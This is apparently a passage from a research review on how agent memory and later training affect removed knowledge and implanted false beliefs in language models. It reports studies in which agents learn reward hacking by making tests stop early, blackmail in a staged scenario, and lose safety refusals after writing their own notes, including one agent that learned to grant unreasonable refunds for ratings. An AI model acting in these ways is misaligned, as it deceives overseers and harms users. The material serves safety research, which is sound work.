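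Suppose an agent has a context window of a million tokens, needs half of it for each task, does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each. These numbers are invented but plausible. The other half of the window would fill up in 500,000 / 10,000 = 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the notes and compresses them. That model could pass its release test with an empty memory and then receive the note about tarn glaze on its first day of deployment. Agents that share a folder could pass the note on even sooner.

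Experiments on accumulating memory mostly measure how agents behave, not whether removed knowledge returns, but they show how much notes can change a system after it has passed a test. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had used. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with its own notes in the prompt. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

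Stored notes can make an agent less safe even when the notes are harmless. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, stored only experience from harmless tasks, and unsafe behaviour increased in all seven models they tested. GPT-4o's rate of compliance with harmful web-browsing tasks rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, so the increase came from the content of the notes and not the longer prompt. Their explanation is that notes on completed tasks describe how to get things done but never when to stop. Adding notes about refusals limited the increase in unsafe behaviour, but the agent then refused more harmless tasks.

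The change can also be sudden. In a customer service simulation by Shao and colleagues, an agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, apparently because it had learned from its notes that refunds earn good ratings. This was a single simulated run, but a test at round 50 would not have predicted the collapse.

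How much a system remembers affects how often its memory causes violations, such as giving out another person's details. For *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved an office assistant's memory at regular intervals, asked the same 40 questions each time, and compared the answers with those of an assistant without memory. In simulated offices, memory caused violations on 30% to 50% of the questions with designs that searched widely through old notes. With a design that favoured recent notes, the rate mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The researchers had picked questions likely to cause violations, so ordinary use would produce far fewer.

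### When notes become training data

A company that keeps its agents' notes can use them as training data. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical system that collects notes for an hour, trains the useful lessons into a copy of the model, and then swaps the copy in. A developer who uses replay may train on the same notes again in later updates. Notes can also reach the weights without anyone at the company deciding to train on them. A reader of the essay recommends publishing notes and documentation where AI companies will scrape them, so that the next generation of models has that knowledge from the start.

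Once a model has trained on the note about tarn glaze, deleting the note is no longer enough, and the developer has to remove the knowledge from the model again. Notes may also be better training data than the chats they come from, because the agent has already filtered out what wasn't useful. It is unknown how many such notes a model would need to relearn a removed subject.

Training an agent on its own output can also erode refusals. Shao and colleagues found that models became steadily less safe as they trained on coding tasks they had generated, although the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

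### Inspecting and deleting

An operator can undo what the system has learned about tarn glaze by deleting both the note and the page, as long as the note has not entered the weights. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends explicit controls on what an agent writes to memory, how long the system keeps it, when the agent can retrieve it and how it is deleted. Correcting a note can also work. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents with misleading notes in memory, an agent with a tool for correcting its memory identified a bad note and gave a safe answer.

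The operator has to find the right note first, and summaries make this difficult. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give the example of two emails that offered two employees severance pay of £15,000 and £25,000. An assistant summarized these as a range for European staff, then promised a third employee £20,000. Neither email contained that promise, and deleting both would have left the summary in place. An assistant could assemble a dangerous procedure in the same way from notes that each look harmless. *Prosaic Continual Learning* also mentions the risk that training agents to keep notes short could lead them to write in a dense shorthand that people find hard to read.

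Al-Tawaha and colleagues built an automatic monitor that examines the retrieved notes before the agent answers. It caught 97% to 98% of the violations, but its other published scores imply that around half of its alarms were false. The monitor checked for misused office information, so one for hazardous science would need its own tests.

Operators can delete only text they control. A company can remove text from its own database, but on the web it can only block pages or searches. Whoever downloads an open-weight model decides what goes into its prompt.

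Keeping knowledge out of a model's weights is still useful when retrieval is filtered or absent. If the weights hold the knowledge, a clever prompt may draw it out even when search is blocked. If they don't, the user or the system has to supply the text, which the operator can block. When the text comes through a search, the operator also has a record of the query and the document. The nine algorithms that no model recovered without hints suggest that missing knowledge can be a real obstacle, although those models had at most 12 billion weights and stronger ones might work out more.

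O'Brien and colleagues point out that the provider of a closed model could keep dual-use knowledge out of the weights and in a separate database, which the model could search only when working for trusted users. The same model would then give full answers to a virologist but not to an anonymous user. For this to last, the provider would have to keep the virologist's sessions out of shared memory and the next round of training.

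## What later training does to implanted beliefs

Later training can undo an implanted belief by returning the model to the truth or by shifting it to a different wrong answer. If the developer wanted to hide a laboratory method, a different wrong answer works almost as well as the implanted one. But either change defeats the purpose if the developer wanted a model under test to act on a particular false picture of its situation.

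### Edited facts

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to edited facts when a model is later fine-tuned for another task. Their 254 configurations covered several open-weight models, three editing methods, up to 10,000 edits and three kinds of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data, mostly common-sense quiz questions, was unrelated to the edited facts.

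The table shows the percentage of 1,000 edits from the zsRE question set that succeeded. An edit succeeds on this set only if the model produces the new answer. MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers. AlphaEdit also restricts its changes to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses.

| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
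| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Even LoRA, which leaves the edited weights unchanged, brought Llama 2 with AlphaEdit from 93% to 50%. Full fine-tuning did far more damage in Llama 2 and almost none in GPT-J, so developers can't plan around a single rate of decay. Edits were usually more fragile when more of them were made at once. With 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, GPT-J fell from 90% to 50% after LoRA.

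A success rate can hide losses, because some edits may start working while others stop. Cheng and colleagues therefore introduced the Edit Flip Ratio, the share of working edits that fail after fine-tuning. If 90 of 100 edits work at first and 18 of those later fail, the ratio is 20%, however many of the other ten begin to work. But the published ratios are hard to reconcile with the success rates. In one test on GPT-J, success fell by less than 5 points from 99.1%, yet the flip ratio was 22.4%. Newly working edits cannot explain the gap, because fewer than 1% of the edits failed before fine-tuning. The success rates are probably more reliable.

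Cheng and colleagues also looked at individual answers. When asked where the engraver Laurent Cars worked, the original model answered Paris. An edit changed this to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. Another edit changed the country of an Indian television programme to Poland, and after fine-tuning the answer reverted to India. The edits that lasted tended to have common words as their answers, such as "English" or "piano", while rarer words such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi, disappeared more easily. These patterns come from a handful of examples that the researchers picked by hand.

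### Why a confident answer can be fragile

Wen and Zhang (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They edited 50 facts already well established in GPT-2 XL, usually one at a time, and compared them with 100 facts that the model had learned in pretraining. They also removed any text containing the main words of these facts from the later training data, so the data could neither contradict nor support an edit.

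A model edited with a method called ROME gave its new answers a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the answers it had learned in pretraining. Yet fine-tuning removed the edited facts, while the model could recall about 80% of the pretrained facts both before and after fine-tuning.

One of the 50 edits changed the model's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 to Apple. The model gave Microsoft a probability of 26% before the edit and Apple 99% after it. Less than half a pass of further training on unrelated web text lowered Apple's probability to 30%. After two passes, the leading answers were Intel (25%) and Nokia (15%), and Microsoft was not in the top three. The pattern held on average across the 50 edits, with the model rarely returning to the correct answer and usually naming something of the same kind.

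Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that ROME erases the old fact well, but the old knowledge may still have been in the weights. A wrong answer reveals little about what the weights contain, just as it does after unlearning. They did not retrain the edited models on the true facts to test whether the models relearned them unusually fast.

They suggest that edited facts are fragile because an edit concentrates a fact in a few weights, often using a single wording, whereas pretraining presents a fact in many wordings, which spreads it over many layers. Suppose an answer needs a total support of 3 to rank first. An edited fact has a support of 10 in one of ten weights, and a pretrained fact has a support of 1 in each of the ten. If later training erases five of these weights at random, the edited fact has a 50% chance of disappearing, while the pretrained fact always keeps a support of 5, which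 is enough to rank first. Both facts began with the same total support, so a test before the later training would not have distinguished them.

When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned only the last few of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, far from the edited one, the edits lasted as well as pretrained facts. Cheng and colleagues trained only the unedited layers of Llama 2, but the success rate of 100 edits still fell from 96% to 72%. They had spread the edits across several layers, so the training was closer to them.

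How well an edit survives later training also depends on the editing method. MALMEN uses a separate network trained to calculate the changes. Its edits lasted about as well as pretrained facts under three of the four kinds of later training that Wen and Zhang tried. Under the fourth, training on short factual statements, the ROME edits did best, possibly because ROME had tied them to sentences of that form.

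### How deep a belief from synthetic documents goes

Synthetic document fine-tuning repeats a claim in thousands of different texts, so if Wen and Zhang's explanation is right, it should produce a more durable belief than an edit does. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared these two methods and a third, stating the false claim in the prompt. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

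They looked for three signs of what they call belief depth:

- *Generality*: the model uses the claim in tasks that only touch on it. A model with the false belief that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should apply it when programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- *Robustness*: the model keeps to the claim when someone challenges it or tells it to think again.
- *Internal representation*: the claim looks like a true statement to a simple classifier, called a probe, that reads the numbers passed between the model's layers.

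The claims fell into four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
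| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Synthetic documents did well on all three signs, except when the claims were egregious. AlphaEdit often changed one consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief. Prompting worked until someone questioned the model.

Slocum and colleagues put implanted beliefs through fairly demanding tests. They told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from first principles, but this only slightly reduced its belief. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out contradictions. Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022, but a model with an implanted belief that it had passed kept insisting that the vote was 52% to 48% in favor, and explained away each objection. Beliefs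 in egregiously false claims were less robust. For example, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to find mistakes in a text.

Longer reasoning also did little to make a model reject implanted false claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and varied how long it reasoned. The model switched between the false claim and the true one in at most 10% of its reasoning. They stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model then began to repeat itself, but current models can reason productively for much longer. They also note that developers may one day train models to question their own beliefs, which the tested models had not learned to do.

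A stricter probe gave a less favorable result. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, then trained probes specifically to pick out the false ones. These probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The probes may have detected only a stylistic trace left by the documents used to implant the claims, so their success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them. Still, where the model represents a false claim differently from its ordinary knowledge, later training could in principle change one without changing the other.

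### Contrary evidence

Argument barely changed these implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues also tested a simulated agent with a web search tool that returned a document describing the truth in detail, and belief in the implanted claim fell sharply. It fell less when the same account came from a user, and least when it came from the system prompt.

However, the original model, which had no implanted belief, was just as easy to sway in the other direction. It had known the truth but usually accepted the false account when the search tool returned it. The fall therefore reflects how readily models adopt what a search returns more than any weakness in the implanted belief. It still matters in practice, because a product with web search may find the true account by itself. Slocum and colleagues warn that developers who rely on implanted beliefs would have to keep agents away from detailed evidence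 against those beliefs.

Showing a model a page that corrects an implanted false belief doesn't change its weights, so the belief returns once the page leaves the context window. A debate also tests only one fixed set of weights, even if it uses many difficult inputs. Further training changes the weights, so a belief could resist every argument and still disappear in the next update. Wen and Zhang's edits had high probabilities, but these didn't measure how long the edits would last, which is a reason not to assume that implanted beliefs are durable.

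### Beliefs installed before instruction training

A developer can implant a belief by training a raw language model on synthetic documents before the training that turns it into an assistant. This provides one of the few direct tests of whether an implanted belief survives later training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Qwen3-14B in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. Their documents described an AI with an unusual concern for animal welfare and mentioned invented companies and other things. They trained the model on these documents, then on 200,000 examples of instructions, science and programming.

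The belief survived later training. When asked whether the invented things were real, the model gave "real" a probability of about 95%, compared with 53% for a control trained on ordinary text instead of the documents. The effect on behaviour was less pronounced. A judge scored the concern for animals shown by the model at 46 out of 100, compared with 29 for the control and 66 for an already finished assistant trained on the documents.

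The difference between 46 and 66 does not measure decay exactly, because the same documents may affect a finished assistant more. Nutter and colleagues also note that 200,000 examples are a small fraction of what a commercial model receives, and that they used no reinforcement learning. The belief was an easy case, too, because nothing in pretraining or in the later examples denied that the invented companies existed.

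Nutter and colleagues' second test involved values instead of facts, and the results were worse. Another group had trained a 120-billion-weight Nemotron model on documents about the principles an AI should follow, then released versions of it from later stages of training. The test was a staged scenario in which an AI agent could blackmail someone. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model did. The first row comes from the other group, and Nutter and colleagues measured the rest.

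| Stage | Control without the documents | Model trained on the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 19 | 0 |
| After instruction training | 37 | 31.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 45 | 32.5 |

The documents had prevented blackmail completely, but after instruction training they reduced it by only about 15%, which could be chance with 400 runs per model. After reinforcement learning, the reduction was 28%. Some of the effect probably remained, but a developer who had tested only the first version would have expected no blackmail.

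To get around this problem, Nutter and colleagues propose a method they call grafting. They train the raw model on the documents, record the change in its weights, and add that change to the finished assistant. On Nemotron, this reduced blackmail to 1.2% after instruction training and 0.2% after reinforcement learning. Because the change is added after the later training, these results don't show that implanted beliefs survive that training. They do suggest that a developer could add the same change again after each update, as long as the new version derives from the same raw model.

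Other results on training with such documents are mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews studies in which the effects lasted through reinforcement learning and others in which they disappeared once the model learned to reason at length. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-32B, one trained only on examples of good behaviour and one trained first on documents about the intended behaviour and then on examples. The same harmless further training eroded the behaviour much less in the second version. This result is encouraging for training on documents, but it comes from a single run and concerns behaviour that both the documents and the examples had taught.

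### Reinforcement learning

An implanted belief can also affect what the model learns next, and tests of the belief's depth turned out to be misleading about this effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program stop before its tests can run. Models that learn to do this in training can also start behaving badly in unrelated ways, such as deceiving users. Earlier work had found that if the prompt during training says that hacking the tests is acceptable, the model still hacks them but mostly doesn't pick up the other bad behaviour.

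Jose and Stastny tested whether an implanted belief could replace the prompt. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (about 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model passed tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It defended the claim in debates, applied it in related contexts and approved of its own hacks. They then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests until the model hacked nearly all of them.

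The belief did not protect the models. On a scale from 0 to 1 that averages several kinds of bad behaviour, models trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, while models that had learned to hack without the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. As in the earlier research, the prompt kept scores close to those of models that had never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened a link between hacking and bad behaviour that the model had already learned in pretraining.

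A second experiment used about 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems that hack their rewards prefer to judge actions by their consequences. The original model did not link the two, and learning to hack through reinforcement learning did not change its moral reasoning. After training on the documents and then the same reinforcement learning, the model judged actions by their consequences much more often, so here the implanted belief did shape the later training as intended.

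Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association that carries through later training, but that it is hard to override an old one with them. The evidence is one model, one set of problems and two beliefs, which differed in more than their novelty. The depth tests measured what the model said before reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows whether the belief guided what the model learned, but not how much of the belief remained afterwards. It is worrying for developers that the belief with the wrong effect had passed every test.

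### New documents against an existing belief

The most obvious threat to an implanted false belief is later training on true documents about the same subject. None of these studies tests this, and Wen and Zhang deliberately removed such documents. The closest evidence comes from the opposite case, in which researchers took models that had already learned the correct facts and trained them on documents that contradicted those facts.

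In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) chose 52 well-known facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest animal, and paired each with a plausible false answer, such as the tiger. They wrote these up as news stories, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and quiz questions, and continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on the resulting documents. They varied the share of documents that gave the false answer.

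When 10% of the documents were false, the models gave the false answer in 5% to 9% of tests. The rate was 27% to 33% with 50% false documents and over 55% with 90% or more. The share of unclear answers stayed roughly the same, so the models mostly switched directly from one answer to the other.

Preferences could also switch suddenly, staying stable over many checkpoints and then flipping within a few. When all the documents were false, the first clear change came after about 1,000 training steps (at most a million tokens, or about 20,000 per fact). Preferences shifted more for common, concrete facts than for specialised facts or those tied to a date, so appearing often in pretraining did not protect the common facts.

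If a few tens of thousands of tokens can displace a fact that pretraining had repeated many times, a false belief built from 20 million synthetic tokens may be no harder to displace. But these were small models, and their new training data contained only the 52 facts, unlike the data in an ordinary update. The training also caused a large drop in their scores on a test of common-sense reasoning. The result is therefore stronger evidence that new documents can overturn a belief than that they would do so in a product, where each subject is a tiny part of the training data.

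### Which beliefs are likely to last

Edits to single facts are the least durable of these methods, since fine-tuning on unrelated text can remove them. Beliefs from synthetic documents have survived some instruction training, at least when nothing contradicted them. But none of these studies tested both under the same later training, so the comparison rests on different models and tests.

A developer can also supply a belief in the prompt instead of training it into the weights. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in a special tag in the prompt, so that the model would learn to accept any fact in the tag. With 10,000 training facts, it acted on a new one in 86% of simple tests, up from 9% for the original model. It abandoned the fact under pressure more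 often than models trained on documents about that particular fact. Later training can't erase a fact that the developer supplies in every prompt, but it could weaken the model's tendency to accept tagged facts. The researchers did not test whether it does.

The plausibility of a false belief matters both when it is implanted and during later training. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to a false answer before training predicted much of how deeply the belief would be implanted. Egregious claims also needed more numerous and varied documents. When training used 2,000 distinct documents repeated many times instead of 40,000, belief in one such claim fell from 80% to 50%, while belief in more plausible claims barely fell. Jose and Stastny's results suggest a similar difference in later training between adding new information and overriding what a model already knows.

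This complicates things for safety researchers who want to replace dangerous facts with false ones, because the false version has to override something the model knows and be close enough to the truth to convince an expert. A developer could first filter the true version out of the training data so that the two don't conflict, but when O'Brien and colleagues tried combining filtering with false documents, it often backfired.

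The variety of the documents probably also matters. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. The model gave the false answer to direct questions about equally often either way, but it applied the claim widely in other tasks only when the documents were varied. Varied wording also made the unlearning in Yoon and colleagues' experiments harder to undo. It is reasonable to guess that varied documents also make a belief last longer, but none of these experiments tested this.

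How long a belief lasts in a product would also depend on how often the subject comes up. Suppose a system trains on a billion user tokens a day, and 20,000 tokens of true text are enough to displace a false belief. That would take 20 days if one token in a million is about the subject, and about 55 years if one in a billion is. User text would constantly contradict a false baking temperature, but it might hardly ever contradict a false detail in an obscure laboratory method, except at a company whose staff use that method.

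None of these studies follows an implanted belief through months of updates from real users. A first version of that experiment would not be expensive, since Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for the documents behind each belief. Someone could continue training their models on ordinary text with a known share of true documents, and compare them at each stage with a control model that never had the false belief.

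## Whether continued learning must lead back to the truth

A general argument predicts what months of real updates would do to an implanted belief. It has four premises:

1. The developer keeps updating the system so that it predicts or acts better.
2. The new data carry traces of the truth.
3. A false or missing belief makes the system less accurate on those data.
4. Updating reduces such costs.

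If all four hold, continued learning will eventually correct the belief, whatever the developer did before release. The best support for this argument is mathematical and concerns an ideal reasoner, not a neural network.

### What the mathematics guarantees

Take tarn glaze again, the invented pottery glaze that needs 5 minutes of firing per millimetre of wall, and suppose that a developer has implanted the belief that it needs 8. Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reasoner would revise this belief after reading a new document:

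odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that 8 minutes is right, divided by the probability that 5 is right. The likelihood ratio is the probability of such a document if 8 is right, divided by its probability if 5 is right.

Suppose the reasoner starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the falsehood, and each document favours the truth by 2 to 1. If the documents are independent, each one halves the odds, so ten of them divide the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and leave the two answers about equally likely. Twenty documents bring the odds to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth.

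Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that this kind of recovery is very general. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) sets out the conditions. The observations must be independent draws from one fixed process, different values of the unknown quantity must produce different distributions of data, and the true value must be a random draw from the reasoner's prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing any data). If these conditions hold, then with probability 1 the reasoner's beliefs concentrate around the true value as data accumulate.

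The last condition is the weak one, because the guarantee can fail for any set of values to which the prior gives zero probability. A prior that puts all its probability on one wrong value satisfies the theorem, but no data can change it. A later theorem by Lorraine Schwartz covers any particular true value, as *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) explains, but it requires the prior to give some probability to values close to the truth.

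David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related result in 1962 about two people who start with different probabilities, P and Q, and observe the same endless stream of data. If every event that is impossible under P is also impossible under Q, their predictions about the whole future converge, with probability 1 according to Q. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies this to learning by letting Q be the true process and P the learner. A learner who rules out nothing that can really happen eventually predicts as well as someone who knows the truth. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that this convergence essentially requires the condition.

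QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* illustrates the process with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One observer starts out expecting about 11% heads and the other about 89%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between their predictions falls from 0.99 to 0.23 after 600 flips. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply to this coin, because both observers spread their probability smoothly over the possible rates of heads and so assign zero probability to exactly 65%. They still converge, as a different theorem shows.

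Unlike Doob's theorem, this one doesn't need independent observations, but it is only about predictions. If two explanations of the world predict the same data forever, the learner may never find out which is true. Premise 3 then fails, because believing the wrong explanation doesn't make the learner's predictions any worse.

### Where an ideal reasoner stays wrong

If the reasoner gives 5 minutes a probability of zero, no number of documents can raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule against such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken. This is less of an obstacle for language models than it sounds, because the last step of a standard model gives every token a probability above zero. By the arithmetic above, about 40 documents would overcome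 odds of a trillion to one against the answer. Reinforcement learning is the exception, since the model would almost never try such an improbable answer.

Copied evidence is a more common problem. If nine of the ten documents about tarn glaze repeat the first, a reasoner who knows this counts all ten as one, and the odds fall only to 500 to 1. Ordinary training makes no such correction, so each copy produces its own gradient step unless the developer removes it. The same flaw makes synthetic document fine-tuning possible. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 documents for one false claim, and an ideal reasoner would have treated them all as the word of a single source.

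Premise 2 fails when the data don't bear on the belief. A page about growing apples is equally probable whether tarn glaze needs 5 minutes or 8, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A belief with many consequences is harder to isolate from evidence. A false belief that gravity follows an inverse cube law would conflict with almost every engineering calculation, while a false firing time conflicts only with what a few potters write.

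An agent's own choices can also keep it from seeing the evidence. Suppose it runs a kiln, always fires for 8 minutes per millimetre, and gets good pots. It can't tell from these results that 5 minutes would have been enough. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study learners whose actions determine what they observe and whose model of the world may be wrong. The actions of such a learner sometimes never converge.

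Finally, the truth may lie outside the hypotheses the reasoner can consider. Tarn glaze needs 5 minutes per millimetre on dry clay and 7.5 on damp clay. Suppose half of all pots are damp, and the reasoner considers only rules with one fixed rate for every pot. With ordinary assumptions about measurement error, the reasoner will become increasingly certain that the rate is 6.25, which is wrong for every pot. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a general version of this result, in which beliefs gather near the available hypotheses closest to the true distribution of the data.

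There may be several equally good hypotheses, and then the reasoner may not settle on any of them. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that beliefs end up confined to a certain set of hypotheses but need not converge within it. A coin makes this easy to see. The coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only a 75% chance of heads and a 25% chance. Each head multiplies the odds by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds are

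3^(heads − tails).

When a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, the lead of heads over tails grows large and then reverses, again and again. The reasoner therefore alternates forever between near certainty of one wrong answer and near certainty of the other.

Large language models can represent a huge range of rules, so this is probably a minor obstacle for simple facts. It may matter more when later training can change only part of the model, as with LoRA.

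### Training follows the text

Training rewards a language model for predicting text accurately, not for being right about kilns. Suppose two thirds of the new documents give the true firing time and one third give the false one. An ideal reasoner who starts at odds of 1,000 to 1 for the false time, and knows that each document is independently right with probability two thirds, will reach odds of about 1,000 to 1 for the true time after 60 documents. A model that predicts the same documents as well as possible will give the true time with probability two thirds, however many more of them it trains on. If the proportions were reversed, the model would give the false time with probability two thirds, and its performance would still be perfect by the standard of premise 1.

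Truth may still have some advantage in training, for instance because true statements fit together better. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models with 3.5 million to about 3 billion weights on mathematical problems that appeared equally often with a right and a wrong solution. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, models above 400 million weights gave the correct solution 54% to 57% of the probability, compared with the 50% that copying the frequencies would give. When a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions, the advantage disappeared, and the correct solution received between 49% and 51%.

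Frequency then decided the outcome. With 60% of the solutions following the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and with 80% it did so in 90%. Krestnikov concludes that training has no built-in "truth compass" in these settings. A model with 86 million weights did favor the truth over one false rule of a different design, preferring the false rule only about 44% of the time, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones. Still, an implanted belief is much more like one consistent rule than like random errors, so these results are a reason not to count on training to filter it out.

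### Errors too cheap to correct

Premise 4 is true of the total loss, but updating need not reduce every part of it. In an extreme case from *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, biographies of 320,000 invented people made up 20% of the training data, so each person accounted for about one token in 1.6 million. A model with 70 million weights trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them.

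A model has limited capacity, and training uses it where it lowers the total loss most. Learning ordinary web text lowered the loss more than learning any one person's birthday, so the model never stored the birthdays. A larger model has room for rarer facts. This reasoning probably applies better to missing knowledge than to false beliefs, since a model that already stores a wrong firing time might not need extra capacity to replace it with the right one.

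Forgetting creates a second obstacle for rare subjects, because training a network on other subjects may weaken the effect of one document before the next arrives. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, ten documents have the same effect whether they arrive in a day or over ten years. Suppose each document adds 1 to the strength of a fact, the strength halves before the next document, and the model needs a strength of 3 to give the answer. The strength after each document is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it always stays below 2. If only a fifth of the strength were lost between documents, it would pass 3 at the fifth document. So if documents arrive too slowly, waiting longer may not help.

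Forgetting also gradually removes the implanted falsehood. But a model can lose a false belief without getting closer to the true one, as the edited facts that drifted from Apple to Intel showed.

### Learning from its own answers

The argument is weakest when the new data come from the model itself. In one common method, which uses no outside evidence, the model answers a question several times, the developer treats the most frequent answer as correct, and training rewards the model for giving it.

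Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives the false one 60% of the time, and the developer takes the majority of three attempts. The false answer wins with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

If training makes the model match these labels, it will give the false answer 64.8% of the time. Four more rounds raise this to 72%, 80%, 90% and 97%. If the model had started by giving the false answer 40% of the time, five rounds would have reduced that to 3%. The procedure amplifies whichever answer is already more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop in real training and says the model becomes harder to correct once a wrong answer dominates.

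Yet this kind of training often works well even when some labels are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain why in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update combines many questions, and they found that a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong labels therefore do harm mainly when they push the weights in the same direction. A hundred errors of size 1 in unrelated directions add up to about 10, but a hundred in the same direction add up to 100.

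In one of their batches, the majority answer was wrong on 76 mathematics problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. In a separate test, they reversed up to 30% of the correct labels at random without changing the direction of the update. When they reversed the same share by a consistent rule, the direction was lost. They expect the method to fail on widely shared misconceptions.

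An implanted belief that affects answers to many questions looks like that kind of shared error. Learning from other questions is also less likely to correct an error about an isolated fact. Getting better at algebra helps a model with many other algebra problems, but it can't work out how long to fire tarn glaze from what it learns on other questions. Even in mathematics, the gains may not last. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that models trained on their own majority answers can improve at first and then collapse.

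Training on generated text has a similar effect on rare facts. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises experiments from 2024 in which successive models trained on the output of earlier ones. The models first drifted away from the original data, and later the rarest events disappeared permanently. If an implanted belief has made the true answer rare in a model's output, this process would tend to eliminate the true answer. Regularly adding new human text prevents this degradation.

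Longer reasoning before each answer can reinforce a model's starting belief instead of correcting it. An ideal reasoner can't predict which way its own beliefs will move, because if it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should already be more confident today. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measured how far language models depart from this ideal by comparing the belief a model expressed at one step of its reasoning with the change that followed. In 51 of 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning, stronger initial beliefs tended to grow stronger still. On disputed questions from an internet debating forum, a difference of 0.4 between two starting beliefs widened by about 0.04 per step on average. Instructions to think critically made little difference overall. On forecasting questions with known outcomes, models with more of this bias made less accurate predictions.

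The models were from 2024 and 2025, and their weights did not change during the test. Training a model on its own conclusions could make the bias permanent, but He and colleagues did not test this.

### When users are the source

Training on what users write can add outside evidence that self-training lacks, but less than it seems to, because some of what users write comes from the model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which users adopt a model's claims, the developer trains the model on what users say, and the repetition on each side is mistaken for independent confirmation.

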